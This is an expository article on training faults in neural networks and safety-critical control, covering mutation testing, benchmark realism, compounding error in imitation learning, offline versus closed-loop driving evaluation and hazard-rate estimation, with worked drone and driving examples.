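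A reinforcement learning program can gather data only from the situations its environment offers, so its training data can be faulty. Nikanjam and colleagues went too far in leaving such faults out of their combined taxonomy on the grounds that the program gathers its own data. In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,787 posts and listed 48 types of fault. One is starting every episode in the same state, which keeps the program from exploring the surrounding states and leads to overfitting. For example, a parking controller that always starts from the same corner of the car park has, in effect, an incomplete dataset.

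Other faults in their list also resemble faults in supervised learning. Training may run for too few iterations, or the program may not put its sensor readings on a common scale. A poor reward function does the same damage as a poor loss function. In the reward function for a four-legged robot, developers have to weigh speed against vibration and energy use by hand, and the weights they choose can greatly affect what the robot learns.

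### Putting faults in on purpose

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. An engineer puts a known fault into a copy of a program, then runs the tests on this "mutant". A test that detects the fault "kills" the mutant. *DeepMutation* (2018) adapted the method to neural networks by putting faults in the training data, the training program or the trained weights.

This is harder for networks than for ordinary programs because two runs of the same training script can, by chance, produce networks that behave differently. In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) therefore train the original and the mutant 20 times each, and count the mutant as killed only if the two sets of accuracies differ significantly and by at least half a standard deviation. Their tool, also called DeepCrime, can insert faults in 24 ways, such as mislabelling some of the examples,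 deleting data, changing the number of epochs or swapping the loss function.

The paper illustrates the scoring with a fault that deletes part of the training data. In a hypothetical case, the damage shows in the accuracy on the full training set when more than 5 per cent of the data are missing, but in the accuracy on the test set only from 25 per cent. A team relying on that test set could therefore lose a fifth of its training data without noticing. Deletions can go up to 99 per cent, so the damage shows on the test set for 74 of the 94 percentage points where it shows on the full training set, which gives the test set a score of 0.79.

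DeepCrime leaves out faults that crash the program, since any test would detect them. It can lower the learning rate but not raise it, so a test set's good DeepCrime score is no direct evidence that the set would expose an excessive rate.

Reinforcement learning has no fixed test set, so Thomas and colleagues test controllers from different starting situations, such as the initial angle of the pole and speed of the cart. They train ten ordinary controllers and ten mutants in matching pairs, then count how often each succeeds or fails. The mutant is killed if it fails significantly more often in at least half of the pairs, excluding pairs in which the ordinary controller did worse. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) reports that whether a mutant counts as killed can depend on the definition used, so scores from different tools are hard to compare.

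### How real the faults are

Researchers test fault-finding tools on benchmarks, which are collections of faulty programs with their corrected versions. In a study released in December 2024 and revised in October 2026, Jahangirova and colleagues examined 490 supposedly real faults from five benchmarks and found 305 suitable for analysis. For each, they checked whether the faulty code, the correction and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic. Of these 305 faults, 47 (15.4 per cent) passed every check.

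Some of the mismatches were drastic. One programmer had asked for help with a network that predicted toxicity from a data file. The benchmark's reproduction trained the network on the list of correct answers quoted in the post, cut into eight columns, instead of on the file. Other reproductions used fewer epochs than the original, which may have added a second training fault to the one they were meant to preserve.

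Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce 90 faults, including some with wrongly shaped data for which they waived the checks on training data. They succeeded with 49, or 54 per cent (52 per cent in the first version of the study). Of 17 faults from the Defects4ML benchmark that they could not reproduce, nine made no significant difference to performance over 20 runs, and in two cases the corrected program did worse than the faulty one. Even when a developer has identified a training fault, its effect on performance can be too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

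Benchmarks are also an unreliable guide to which faults are common. *TensorMutation* (2026) cites a benchmark in which wrong activation functions, epoch counts, learning rates, loss functions and optimisers made up 73.55 per cent of the recorded fault types. But nearly all published collections contain faults in the training program rather than in the data. The developers in the 2019 survey met data faults most often and were most likely to call them critical.

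Artificial faults are easier to obtain in large numbers than real ones, but they imitate real faults imperfectly. Jahangirova and colleagues judged that DeepCrime could fully imitate 20 per cent of the 305 benchmark faults. The share rises to 43 per cent when two benchmarks that suit the tool poorly are excluded. DeepCrime is also limited because it inserts one mistake at a time, while 38 per cent of the faults combined several.

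A mutant might still behave like a real fault without sharing its cause. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (December 2025), Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski tested this with 86 real faults, training each network five times. For every test input, they estimated how often the mutant was wrong where the original network was right, and did the same for the network with the real fault. They then compared the two patterns using two measures.

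For example, suppose a mutant fails on three inputs with probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the real fault causes failures on the same inputs with probabilities 0.6, 0 and 1. The smaller probabilities for each input add up to an overlap of 0.6. The mutant's probabilities add up to 1.2, so half of its failures also occur with the real fault, and the "coupling strength" is 0.5. The larger probabilities for each input add up to 2.2, so the similarity of the two patterns is only 0.6/2.2, or about 0.27.

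The actual results were close to these invented numbers. Most ways of inserting a fault before training had a median coupling strength above 0.5, but their median similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Tests that catch such mutants therefore have a fair chance of catching the real fault, but the mutant and the real fault fail on largely different inputs. Mutants made by editing the finished weights were less realistic on both measures, though they take much less computation because they need no retraining. Their lower realism is unsurprising, because the 2019 taxonomy contains no fault that consists of changing weights after training. Data faults were the hardest to imitate by either method.

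Liem and a co-author at Delft University of Technology raise the more basic question of whether mutation testing of neural networks still matches the original meaning of the method. They liken the training algorithm to a programmer and the trained model to the program it writes. On that view, a fault in the training script changes the programmer, whereas classical mutation testing changes the program.

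### Accuracy and danger

Most of these experiments involve classifiers. In the five benchmarks, about 75 per cent of the tasks are classification, and 52 of the 90 faults with well-known datasets involve MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Ahmed and colleagues excluded networks that output a continuous number, such as a steering angle, which can be wrong by any amount rather than simply right or wrong.

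Accuracy can miss a fault even in a classifier. In one case that Ahmed and colleagues examined, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and only the loss differed. For a controller, the average loss can be just as uninformative. A car that always steers 0.5 degrees off target has the same average squared error, 0.25, as a car that steers perfectly except for one second in every hour, when it is 30 degrees off. The first car needs a small correction, but the second may leave its lane at full speed.

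Counting failed episodes, as Thomas and colleagues do, is closer to what matters in a controller, but it counts a parking manoeuvre that stops short of the space the same as one that hits another car. To link a training fault to a hazard, an analyst also has to know which inputs expose the fault. *TopoMap* (2025) notes that earlier studies of deep-learning faults had not tried to characterise those inputs.

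## How a badly trained network makes a control loop fail

### A controller with one weight

A drone has to fly along a straight line. Its deviation to one side is x metres. Ten times a second, a controller reads x and commands a sideways correction u, and the deviation becomes

next x = 1.1x + u

Without correction, a deviation of 1 m would grow by 10 per cent per step and pass 10 m in 2.5 seconds. An expert controller commands u = −0.5x, which leaves 0.6x after each step, so the same deviation shrinks to 6 mm within a second.

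A network with a single weight k learns to copy the expert by imitation. Its command is u = −kx, so the right value of k is 0.5. It trains on one example per step, from states with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the recorded commands contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. When the trained network flies the drone, the deviation follows

next x = (1.1 − k)x

The deviation shrinks only if 1.1 − k is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0.1 and 2.1. If k is below 0.1, the network corrects too weakly and the drone drifts away. If k is above 2.1, the drone overshoots the line by more each time, as a weight overshoots its optimum when the learning rate is above 2/λ.

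The learning rate determines how closely k settles around 0.5. By the variance formula for a single weight, the standard deviation of k is about 0.02 at η = 0.01 and 0.30 at η = 0.5. At the lower rate, the stability limit of 0.1 is almost 19 standard deviations from the expert's value, so training will practically never end past it. At the higher rate, training still does not diverge, but the limit is only 1.3 standard deviations away, so the engineer could save an unstable checkpoint by chance. If k were normally distributed, about 9 per cent of checkpoints would be unstable. The true share is probably smaller, because rare large excursions account for part of the variance.

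The table compares five possible checkpoints. The error is the average squared difference between the network's commands and the recorded ones. Each flight starts 1 m from the line.

| k | Factor per step | Squared error | Deviation after 1 s | Deviation after 4.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.29 | 1.63 m | 10.4 m |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.60 m | 0.09 m |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.01 m | almost 0 |
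| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.29 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The checkpoints with k = 0.05 and k = 0.95 have the same loss because they are equally far from the expert's value. But with k = 0.05 the drone crosses a safety boundary 10 m from the line at step 48, after 4.8 seconds, whereas with k = 0.95 it comes within 3 cm of the line in two steps. The checkpoint with k = 1.10 has the largest error of all and returns the drone to the line at once. Squaring the errors removes their sign, which matters most here because the drone is in danger when the controller corrects too little, but not when it corrects somewhat too much.

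The loss does give some warning of instability. A perfect copy of the expert would have an error of 0.09, all of it due to noise in the recorded commands, and the unstable checkpoint has more than three times as much. Rejecting every checkpoint with an error of 0.25 or more would exclude all the unstable ones, along with some good ones. But calculating that threshold requires the drone's equation of motion and the noise level, and a team that trains a network on recordings may know neither.

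The example is much simpler than a real controller. The network responds in proportion to x at any distance, even at 10 m, which is ten standard deviations outside its training data. The training states are independent of one another, unlike successive states in a recorded flight, and the drone flies without gusts, sensor noise or limits on its motors. The high learning rate and noisy commands make the effect visible in a single weight. The result depends on the drone drifting away without control. If its deviation instead shrank by 10 per cent per step, a network with k = 0.05 would multiply it by 0.85 each step, and the same weight defect would do no harm.

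*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* includes tests of networks trained to copy an expert on two simple systems. The first system was linear, and the networks copied the expert so closely that their reward hardly varied between checkpoints. The second behaved like a spring, but a run ended with an infinite penalty if the position fell below a threshold. With a constant learning rate of 0.3, the reward varied widely between checkpoints, while the loss varied only slightly. An excessive learning rate therefore doesn't always make a control loop fail, but it can if a small change in the weights is enough to push the system past a limit.

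### How small errors grow

In the drone example, the network's flaw is the same at every distance from the line. A real network is usually most accurate on states like those in its training data. When that data comes from a good expert, who seldom strays far from the intended path, it has fewer examples of states off the path. A small error that takes the machine slightly off the path is therefore likely to lead to a larger one, which takes it farther off. Researchers call this compounding error.

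Ross and Bagnell derived a limit on it for imitation learning in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps

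cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 and the controller issues ten commands a second for a minute, so that T = 600. On the expert's own states, the copy would make 0.06 mistakes per minute on average. Now suppose that after one mistake, every later command is wrong too. Each first mistake then leads to between 1 and 600 wrong commands, depending on when it happens, or about 300 on average. The expected number of wrong commands per minute therefore rises from 0.06 to about 18. The theorem's limit is 36. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also attributes the square in the formula to the learner's inability to recover from a mistake.

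This quadratic growth is a worst case, though it does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues also prove that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from the copy's mistakes within a few steps. But ε must then be measured on the states that the copy itself reaches, which the expert's recordings may not include. Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects these states by letting the copy act. It then asks the expert what to do in each state, adds the answers to the training data and retrains the copy. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that methods that question the expert can't beat plain copying in the worst case.

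Counting wrong actions works better for a game with a few buttons than for steering. A steering network almost never outputs exactly the expert's angle, so ε is close to 1 and the limit is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) therefore compares the sizes of the errors. It proves that if the learned controller is of a simple, smooth kind, the errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert and the machine are both smooth and stable. If the machine may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth. The drone with k = 0.05 is a simple example of such growth, since its deviation increases by 5 per cent at every step.

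### When the learning rate never comes down

The best direct evidence about the learning rate comes from simulated robots. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block and colleagues trained expert controllers by reinforcement learning, then trained networks to imitate them from 900 recorded runs of 1,000 steps each. On a two-legged walker, the reward could change by more than half of the maximum between neighbouring checkpoints. These jumps persisted with an unlimited supply of fresh recordings, so a shortage of data was not the cause.

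Their usual schedule lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of training. In some runs they left it at its starting value instead, which is an easy mistake to make. The table gives the final reward for four other robots as a share of the expert's. Each figure is the median of three runs.

| Robot | Loss, rate lowered | Reward, rate lowered | Loss, rate constant | Reward, rate constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
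| Hopper | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.042 | 0.73 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.011 | 0.60 | 0.046 | 0.27 |
| Ant | 0.052 | 0.97 | 0.083 | 0.97 |
| Humanoid | 0.020 | 1.00 | 0.069 | 0.99 |

The constant rate raised the loss on all four robots, so anyone who had also trained with a falling rate would have noticed. But the size of the increase did not predict how much the fault mattered. The loss more than tripled for the humanoid, which walked as well as before, but only slightly more than doubled for the one-legged hopper, which lost a quarter of its reward. As in the drone example, the damage depends on the machine as well as the size of the error.

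There was a cheap remedy for part of the damage. Block and colleagues kept a running average of the weights during training and tested the averaged network, which smooths out the movement from step to step. With the constant rate, this raised the hopper's final reward from 0.73 to 0.89. It helped the HalfCheetah much less, from 0.27 to 0.34. (Reward is also only a rough guide to safety, since a robot can lose it by moving slowly as well as by falling.)

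### What offline tests miss

Engineers usually test a new network offline first, by comparing its outputs with recorded commands. In these tests, the outputs don't affect the next input, so errors cannot compound. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such tests cannot measure a network's ability to recover. In a closed-loop test, the network controls a vehicle, nearly always a simulated one because real crashes are expensive and dangerous.

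Codevilla, López and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), using 45 steering networks in the driving simulator CARLA. They varied the amount of training data from 0.2 to 80 hours, as well as the number of layers, the loss function and other training choices. Each evaluation consisted of 25 trips across a town. In an unfamiliar town, the absolute correlation between a network's squared steering error and its share of completed trips was only 0.39. They had left out the half of the networks with the worst offline results, which tends to lower a correlation. The result therefore shows that offline error is poor at ranking fairly good networks, but a large error may still identify a bad one.

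Two of the networks had similar average steering errors but drove very differently. One, trained on squared error with a single forward-facing camera, crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The other, trained on absolute error with three cameras, completed most of its trips. The first network's recorded outputs contained a large but brief error in a bend, which hardly affected its average error.

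Lower error sometimes went with worse driving. Codevilla and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. In the town that supplied the training data, the network trained without dropout had a squared error of 0.0014 and completed 23 of 25 trips. With a little dropout, the error was 0.0010 and the network completed 21 trips. With a lot, the error was 0.0007 and it completed 19. Chance could explain these differences in completed trips, but the network with the lowest squared error drove best in only six of twelve such comparisons. Counting how often the steering angle was off by more than a tenth of the correct angle identified the best-driving network in ten of the twelve.

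Better test data also raised the correlation, from 0.39 to 0.54 when the test recordings included disturbances that the expert had to correct, and to 0.77 when they included images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to each side. Those images resemble what the network sees when the car is pointing the wrong way. This fits the theory of compounding errors, in which whether a small mistake stays small depends on how well the network performs away from the expert's path.

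In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three publicly available steering networks in the same 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed offline if its average error was below 2.5 degrees, and passed in closed loop if the car stayed within about 1 m of the centre of its lane.

| Network | Passed offline | Passed offline, failed in closed loop | Failed offline | Failed offline, passed in closed loop |
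|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 40 | 37 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 57 | 15 | 0 |
| Komanda | 66 | 53 | 24 | 1 |

In 150 of the 194 cases (77 per cent) where a network passed the offline test, it failed when it drove the car. The reverse happened only twice, both times on a road too short for the car to drift 1 m. The networks drove poorly, each failing at least 72 of the 90 scenarios, and they had been trained on real video rather than simulated images. A better network would presumably fail less often, but a poor one is the relevant case for a training fault.

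In one scenario, the error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. This can happen when the errors are mostly in the same direction. A car at 30 km/h that heads 1 degree to one side moves 1 m sideways in about seven seconds. Errors that alternated between left and right would largely cancel out, but their average absolute error would be the same. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, under which the offline test would be good enough, but no condition they found predicted agreement between the tests with an accuracy above 71 per cent.

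Many newer driving networks plan a path for the next few seconds, and offline tests measure how far that path is from the one a human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compiles published results for such networks. Across seven of them, the rank correlation between this distance and the closed-loop driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller distances always went with better scores. With so few networks, a correlation of this size could easily be chance. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score.

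Another offline test, the NAVSIM benchmark, did much better. It measures whether the planned path would hit anything or leave the road, and how much progress it makes. Across eight networks, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. Offline tests can therefore be informative if they measure a plan's likely consequences instead of its resemblance to a human driver's plan. But NAVSIM replays recorded traffic, so other cars do not react to the network's output, and it evaluates only four seconds at a time.

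A driving score is also an imperfect measure of danger. SafeDrive had the best result of the eight networks on NAVSIM's collision measure and came third overall in that benchmark, but it came only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower place to penalties for driving too slowly, so the drop is not evidence that SafeDrive was less safe. Offline error can also overstate danger because, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, it often penalises valid alternatives. A car that passes an obstacle on the left when the recorded driver passed it on the right has a large error but may be safe.

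Offline error can still help find training faults. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five driving networks and found that the worst one offline was also the worst in closed loop, although the best one offline was not the best in closed loop. Wang and colleagues also cite research by Waymo, a self-driving car company, which found that closed-loop failures fell steadily with offline loss as data and computing power increased within one family of network designs. This is encouraging because engineers looking for a training fault usually compare networks of one design. But a steady trend across large changes in data and computing power is weak evidence about neighbouring checkpoints in one run, where the two-legged walker's reward varied so widely.

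### Driving with faults inserted on purpose

The comparisons so far mostly involve networks that were meant to work. Mutation testing lets researchers study faults more directly, because they know what went wrong in training. DeepCrime, a tool that inserts faults before training, comes with a collection of 850 saved mutants, including versions of a self-driving car network. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) used this collection to test tools that find and repair faults. For networks that output continuous numbers, it kept the mutants whose average loss was between 1.5 and 5 times that of the original.

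This kind of filter makes sense for testing repair tools, but it does not separate dangerous mutants from harmless ones. The drone checkpoints with k = 0.05 and k = 0.95 both have about 3.25 times the error of a perfect copy. The filter would keep both, although only one lets the drone cross the boundary.

*MarMot* (2023) recorded faulty networks driving around circuits until they went out of bounds. It created the faults with three of DeepCrime's methods, one of which replaced the correct steering angle with a random value for 15 or 20 per cent of the training images. It trained ten networks for each setting and chose at random which ones to record. The paper suggests that broken lane markings and an extra line on one circuit may have made the faulty networks leave it sooner, which would fit a weight defect that certain inputs trigger.

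These recordings show that a network with a known training fault can drive a car off the track. They were made to collect failures for testing monitors, and each continued until the car went out of bounds, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. That would require a fixed driving time and a comparison with well-trained networks on the same circuits.

Leaving the track is a crude measure of bad driving, because a network that weaves within its lane passes the test but may leave the track on a narrower road. In *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021) extracted 126 finer measures from research on human drivers and checked how well each agreed with people's judgements of self-driving cars. Jahangirova's keynote talk, *Oracle Generation for Autonomous Driving*, describes the next step, using the measures that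 agreed best, together with mutation testing, to build automatic checks for faulty driving. Human judgement is a sensible starting point, though people may rate a smooth drive highly even if the car passes too close to a cyclist.

*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) separates faults that change the driving from faults that make it unsafe. A test "weakly kills" a mutant if the steering or throttle differs from the original's but safety does not, and "strongly kills" it if the difference breaks a safety rule that the original obeyed. In a test that starts the drone 1 m from the line, k = 0.95 would be only weakly killed, while k = 0.05 would be strongly killed if the flight lasted at least 4.8 seconds. A three-second test would end with the k = 0.05 drone 4.3 m from the line, still inside the boundary.

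Shin also argues that looking at faults in a single network is too narrow a way to test a whole car, because many accidents arise from the way its parts interact. Shin therefore proposes altering the messages between these parts, for example by removing a detected obstacle for one second of a simulated drive. A tester could then study the effect of a wrong output without retraining anything, but would not learn which training fault, if any, would produce that output. Shin has not yet tested the proposal in experiments. In simulators such as CARLA, the same network may drive slightly differently each time it runs the same scenario, so a tester would have to repeat both the original and the faulty drives many times before blaming the fault for a crash.

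## When a wrong output becomes a hazard

A wrong output from a network is different from a danger to the machine. A wrong command may do no harm, and the loss of the Mars Polar Lander showed that a dangerous state can arise without any component failing.

### Accuracy, requirements and safety

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) distinguishes inaccurate outputs from hazardous ones by comparing each output with three limits. The accuracy bound is how close an output must be to a reference value, such as the correct label or the action with the highest reward, to count as accurate. The requirement is the prediction error beyond which the network has failed. The safety threshold is the prediction error beyond which the whole system enters a hazardous state.

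Suppose a network estimates how far a car is from the edge of its lane. Its developers count an estimate as accurate if it is within 10 cm, and the requirement allows errors of up to 30 cm. If the network overestimates the distance, the car moves toward the edge by the amount of the error. The error becomes unsafe when it exceeds the space the car actually has, which changes from road to road.

| Error | Space to the edge | Compared with accuracy bound and requirement | Result |
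|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 60 cm | Accurate | Safe |
| 8 cm | 5 cm | Accurate | Unsafe |
| 20 cm | 60 cm | Not accurate, but meets the requirement | Safe |
| 20 cm | 15 cm | Not accurate, but meets the requirement | Unsafe |
| 40 cm | 60 cm | Failed | Safe |
| 40 cm | 15 cm | Failed | Unsafe |

An error of 40 cm is a failure but not a hazard when there are 60 cm to spare. With only 15 cm to spare, an error of 20 cm creates a hazard even though it meets the requirement, presumably because whoever wrote the requirement did not consider such a narrow lane. Smith and colleagues therefore want developers to derive the network's safety threshold from the limits of the whole system, instead of assuming that the requirement already includes it.

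A single limit on the size of the error is a simplification, as they acknowledge. For the drone with one weight, the threshold would also have to depend on the direction of the error, and in a real machine it would probably depend on speed and position too.

### Four ways to contribute to a hazard

Smith and colleagues define "hazard contribution modes" as the ways a network's output can lead to a hazardous state. They sort these modes by whether the output is accurate or in error, and by whether the performance was expected or unexpected. Performance is expected if, on inputs that the system's requirements cover, the network does at least as well in operation as in validation. It is unexpected if developers neither anticipated the output nor saw anything like it in validation.

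The removed lane marking is their example of an output that is expected, accurate and hazardous. Road workers have moved a lane and removed the old line, but traces remain visible. The training data contained no removed or temporary markings. The network detects the old line and measures the distance to it correctly, so the car follows it into the neighbouring lane. A better learning rate would not help, because it would only make the network measure the distance to the wrong line more exactly.

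Whether a network that follows the wrong line is inaccurate depends on the reference used to judge its output. The output is accurate if the training labels gave the distance to the nearest visible line, but badly wrong if they gave the distance to the edge of the lane now in force. Smith and colleagues define accuracy relative to what the network learned to optimise, which may differ from the requirements. This makes the category useful for tracing training faults, because it covers cases in which training succeeded at the wrong task.

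The same lane-keeping car can also enter a hazardous state on an ordinary road with clear markings. Small errors from the sensors, their placement and the image processing may add up until the network places the edge of the lane farther away than it is. The car then leaves its lane while following a steering command meant to keep it there. This is expected performance with error, and the developers failed to check whether errors of a familiar kind could together exceed the safety threshold.

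An example of unexpected but accurate performance is an unmanned aircraft that learned to avoid collisions by reinforcement learning. Banking left earned a high reward in some training situations, so the controller learned to do it. In service, another aircraft appears at short range on a head-on course, and the rules of the air require both to bank right. Because the aircraft are facing each other, one's left is the other's right, so an unmanned aircraft that banks left turns into the path of a pilot who obeys the rule. If the simulated traffic in training always flew straight on, a left turn would have earned the same reward as a right turn.

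The remaining mode is unexpected performance with error. For example, a pedestrian-detection network scores well on average in validation but misses a person in dark clothes against a dark background in poor visibility, so the car does not brake. Smith and colleagues attribute such misses to a difference between training inputs and those in service, together with validation that did not cover the rare case.

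Whether a problem counts as expected depends on what the developers knew. Once they have seen the network miss one pedestrian in dark clothes, they can hardly call the next miss unexpected. Smith and colleagues concede that expected and unexpected problems differ little in their causes or in their effect on safety. The distinction matters mainly for how developers respond. They can often prevent a problem they foresee by changing the data or the loss function, but they depend more on detection and recovery in operation for one they did not foresee. But adding varied data carelessly to prevent a problem can keep training from converging.

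The modes also help to sort training faults. An excessive learning rate would normally contribute to a hazard through erroneous outputs, since it leaves the weights some distance from their best values. A wrong reward function, or a dataset without roadworks, can contribute through accurate outputs. Smith and colleagues do not draw this distinction. Their example causes of expected performance with error include poor sampling, unsuitable objectives and inadequate validation, but not the settings of the training algorithm. An analyst who relied on their list alone could overlook the learning rate.

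The list of hazard contribution modes is not presented as complete. It is meant to supplement failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how a component can fail and how each failure would affect the system. Some failure modes never lead to a hazard, and hazard contribution modes include outputs that are not failures.

### What decides whether a wrong command matters

The danger of a wrong command depends heavily on the machine's state when the command arrives. Without correction, the drone in the earlier example drifts 10 per cent farther from its line every tenth of a second. Suppose its network otherwise copies the expert well but suddenly outputs zero. If the drone is 10 cm off the line, it takes 4.9 seconds to pass the safety boundary 10 m away. From 1 m it takes 2.5 seconds, and from 5 m only 0.8 seconds.

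The duration of the failure matters for the same reason. If the network recovers after half a second, the drone is still inside the boundary from any of these starting points, and normal control brings it back. If the failure lasts a full second, a drone that started 1 m off the line has drifted to 2.6 m and can still return, but one that started at 5 m has reached 13 m. A random sensor glitch may end after one reading, whereas a weight defect triggered by low sun can keep producing wrong commands until the sun sets or the road turns.

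Exposure is how often the machine encounters situations in which a wrong output would matter. Suppose a car spends 2 per cent of its driving time on unlit roads and encounters a pedestrian there once in every ten hours of such driving. A network that cannot detect pedestrians in the dark could then cause a hazard about once in every 500 hours of driving. A delivery company that moves the same car to night shifts could increase this rate many times over without changing the software. Exposure also affects whether a hazard leads to an accident, since a drone that drifts off course over an empty field is unlikely to hit anybody.

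The rest of the system can block a wrong command or make a correct one dangerous. A steering limiter may turn a violent swerve into a slow drift that the driver has time to correct. But an accurate distance measurement is out of date if it reaches the steering half a second late, because the car has moved. Smith and colleagues leave such interactions out of their analysis, although they note that a component's contribution to a hazard often depends on them.

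### A simple estimate

An engineer can combine several of these factors in a rough estimate:

hazard rate = demands per hour × chance of a wrong output × chance that it is not caught in time

A demand is an occasion on which the machine will enter a hazardous state unless it responds correctly, such as an obstacle in the car's path. Suppose a car meets two demands an hour, the network responds wrongly to one in 200, and the monitor and backup controller together miss one wrong response in ten. Then the hazard rate is

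2 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.001 per hour

or one hazard in 1,000 hours on average. If one hazard in twenty led to harm, there would be an accident every 20,000 hours. For a single private car this may seem remote, but a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would enter a hazardous state ten times a day and have an accident every other day.

Under the formula, if a training fault such as an excessive learning rate doubles the chance of a wrong output to 0.01, the hazard rate also doubles, unless the backup improves enough to miss only one wrong response in twenty.

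An output has to count as wrong if it is unsafe in the situation, whatever its distance from the reference value. If "wrong" meant far from the reference value, the car that follows a removed lane marking would add nothing to the hazard rate, because its prediction error is small. The formula leaves out wrong outputs that create a danger where there was none, such as hard braking on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. An engineer would have to estimate those separately, per hour of driving instead of per demand.

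### From prediction errors to failures

The chance of a wrong output is the hardest of the three numbers to obtain. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) propose estimating it by measuring how often a classifier is wrong and adding a margin for inputs that the measurement did not cover. They would then use the result to calculate the probability of a hazard and compare that with a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate that the safety requirements accept. This goes further than usual practice for conventional software. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, relies on rigorous development to make the remaining risk acceptable and does not require an explicit estimate of its probability.

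Kaindl and Kramer distinguish the probability of an error from the probability of a failure. They use "error" to mean a wrong answer and "failure" to mean the complete loss of the component's ability to do its job, which a computer breakdown can also cause. Dependability research commonly defines failure more broadly, so that a single wrong command may count as one. Under either definition, an error rate differs from a failure rate because tests usually count errors per input, while a single demand may last for many inputs.

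Suppose a camera network misses a pedestrian in one image out of ten, and the car brakes too late only if the network misses the same person in ten images in a row. If the misses were independent, this would happen once in ten billion encounters. If the network saw a given person either in every image or in none, it would happen once in ten encounters. The error rate per image is the same in both cases. The real rate of late braking will lie between these extremes, and for a weight defect it will probably be closer to one in ten, because the person's clothes and the background hardly change from one image to the next.

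Measuring failures per demand avoids this problem but takes more testing. A network has to handle 598 independent demands without a wrong response before testers can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of one is below 0.005. Ten thousand images of the same street corner may count as only a few independent demands.

Kaindl and Kramer suggest setting the margin with a generalisation bound, a formula that limits a network's true error rate to the measured rate plus a term that depends on the type of model and the training data. The bound holds with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent. When they wrote, a leading bound was orders of magnitude above the measured error, although it ranked networks in roughly the right order. Replacing a measured rate of 0.005 with a bound of 0.5 would raise the estimated hazard rate from 0.001 to 0.1 per hour, which would rule out almost any network.

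If the bound is too high, Kaindl and Kramer would add training data, especially rare cases and near misses, and try again. But they note that adding hand-picked cases can break the statistical assumption that the test data resemble the data in service. Their proposal sketches a method but includes no worked example for a real machine.

### Why training faults strain the estimate

Copies of a network have identical weights, so a weight defect in one car is in all of them. Mechanical parts wear out at different times, so when one car's brake pump fails, the pumps in other cars usually keep working. In the fleet of 1,000 cars, a hazard rate of 0.001 per hour per car means one hazard an hour on average while all the cars are driving. If the hazards were independent, the chance of ten or more in a given hour would be about one in nine million. But if they all arose in weather that affects the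 whole fleet for one hour in a hundred, there would be about 100 hazards in that hour and none in the other 99. Emergency services and remote operators could not plan for both cases in the same way, even though the average is the same.

Adding a second copy of a network also gives no protection against its wrong outputs, because both copies have the same weights and make the same errors. If the network responds wrongly to one demand in 200, both copies would be wrong on that same one in 200, whereas two independent networks with that error rate would both be wrong on only one in 40,000. Networks trained separately on the same incomplete dataset may not do much better than copies.

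Even for a single car, the multiplication can go wrong when wrong outputs cluster in particular conditions. Suppose 1 per cent of demands come in low sun. The network responds wrongly to 40 per cent of these and to 0.1 per cent of the others, which still gives an average of 0.005. The monitor uses the same camera, so it misses 60 per cent of wrong outputs in low sun and 9.5 per cent otherwise. An engineer who tested it with wrong outputs inserted at random demands would find an average of 10 per cent. All three numbers in the original estimate are therefore correct as averages, but the actual hazard rate is

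2 × (0.01 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.095) ≈ 0.005 per hour

or five times the estimate. During an hour of driving into low sun the rate is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, or nearly one hazard every two hours.

In principle, the remedy is to make a separate estimate for each condition. Kaindl and Kramer compare this with hardware, whose chance of failure varies with temperature, and suggest separate models for a Californian highway and an old Italian city. They also want a classifier to give no answer outside the conditions it has learned. With a training fault, however, engineers often don't know which conditions to separate, because if they had thought of one such as low sun, they would probably have included it in the training data.

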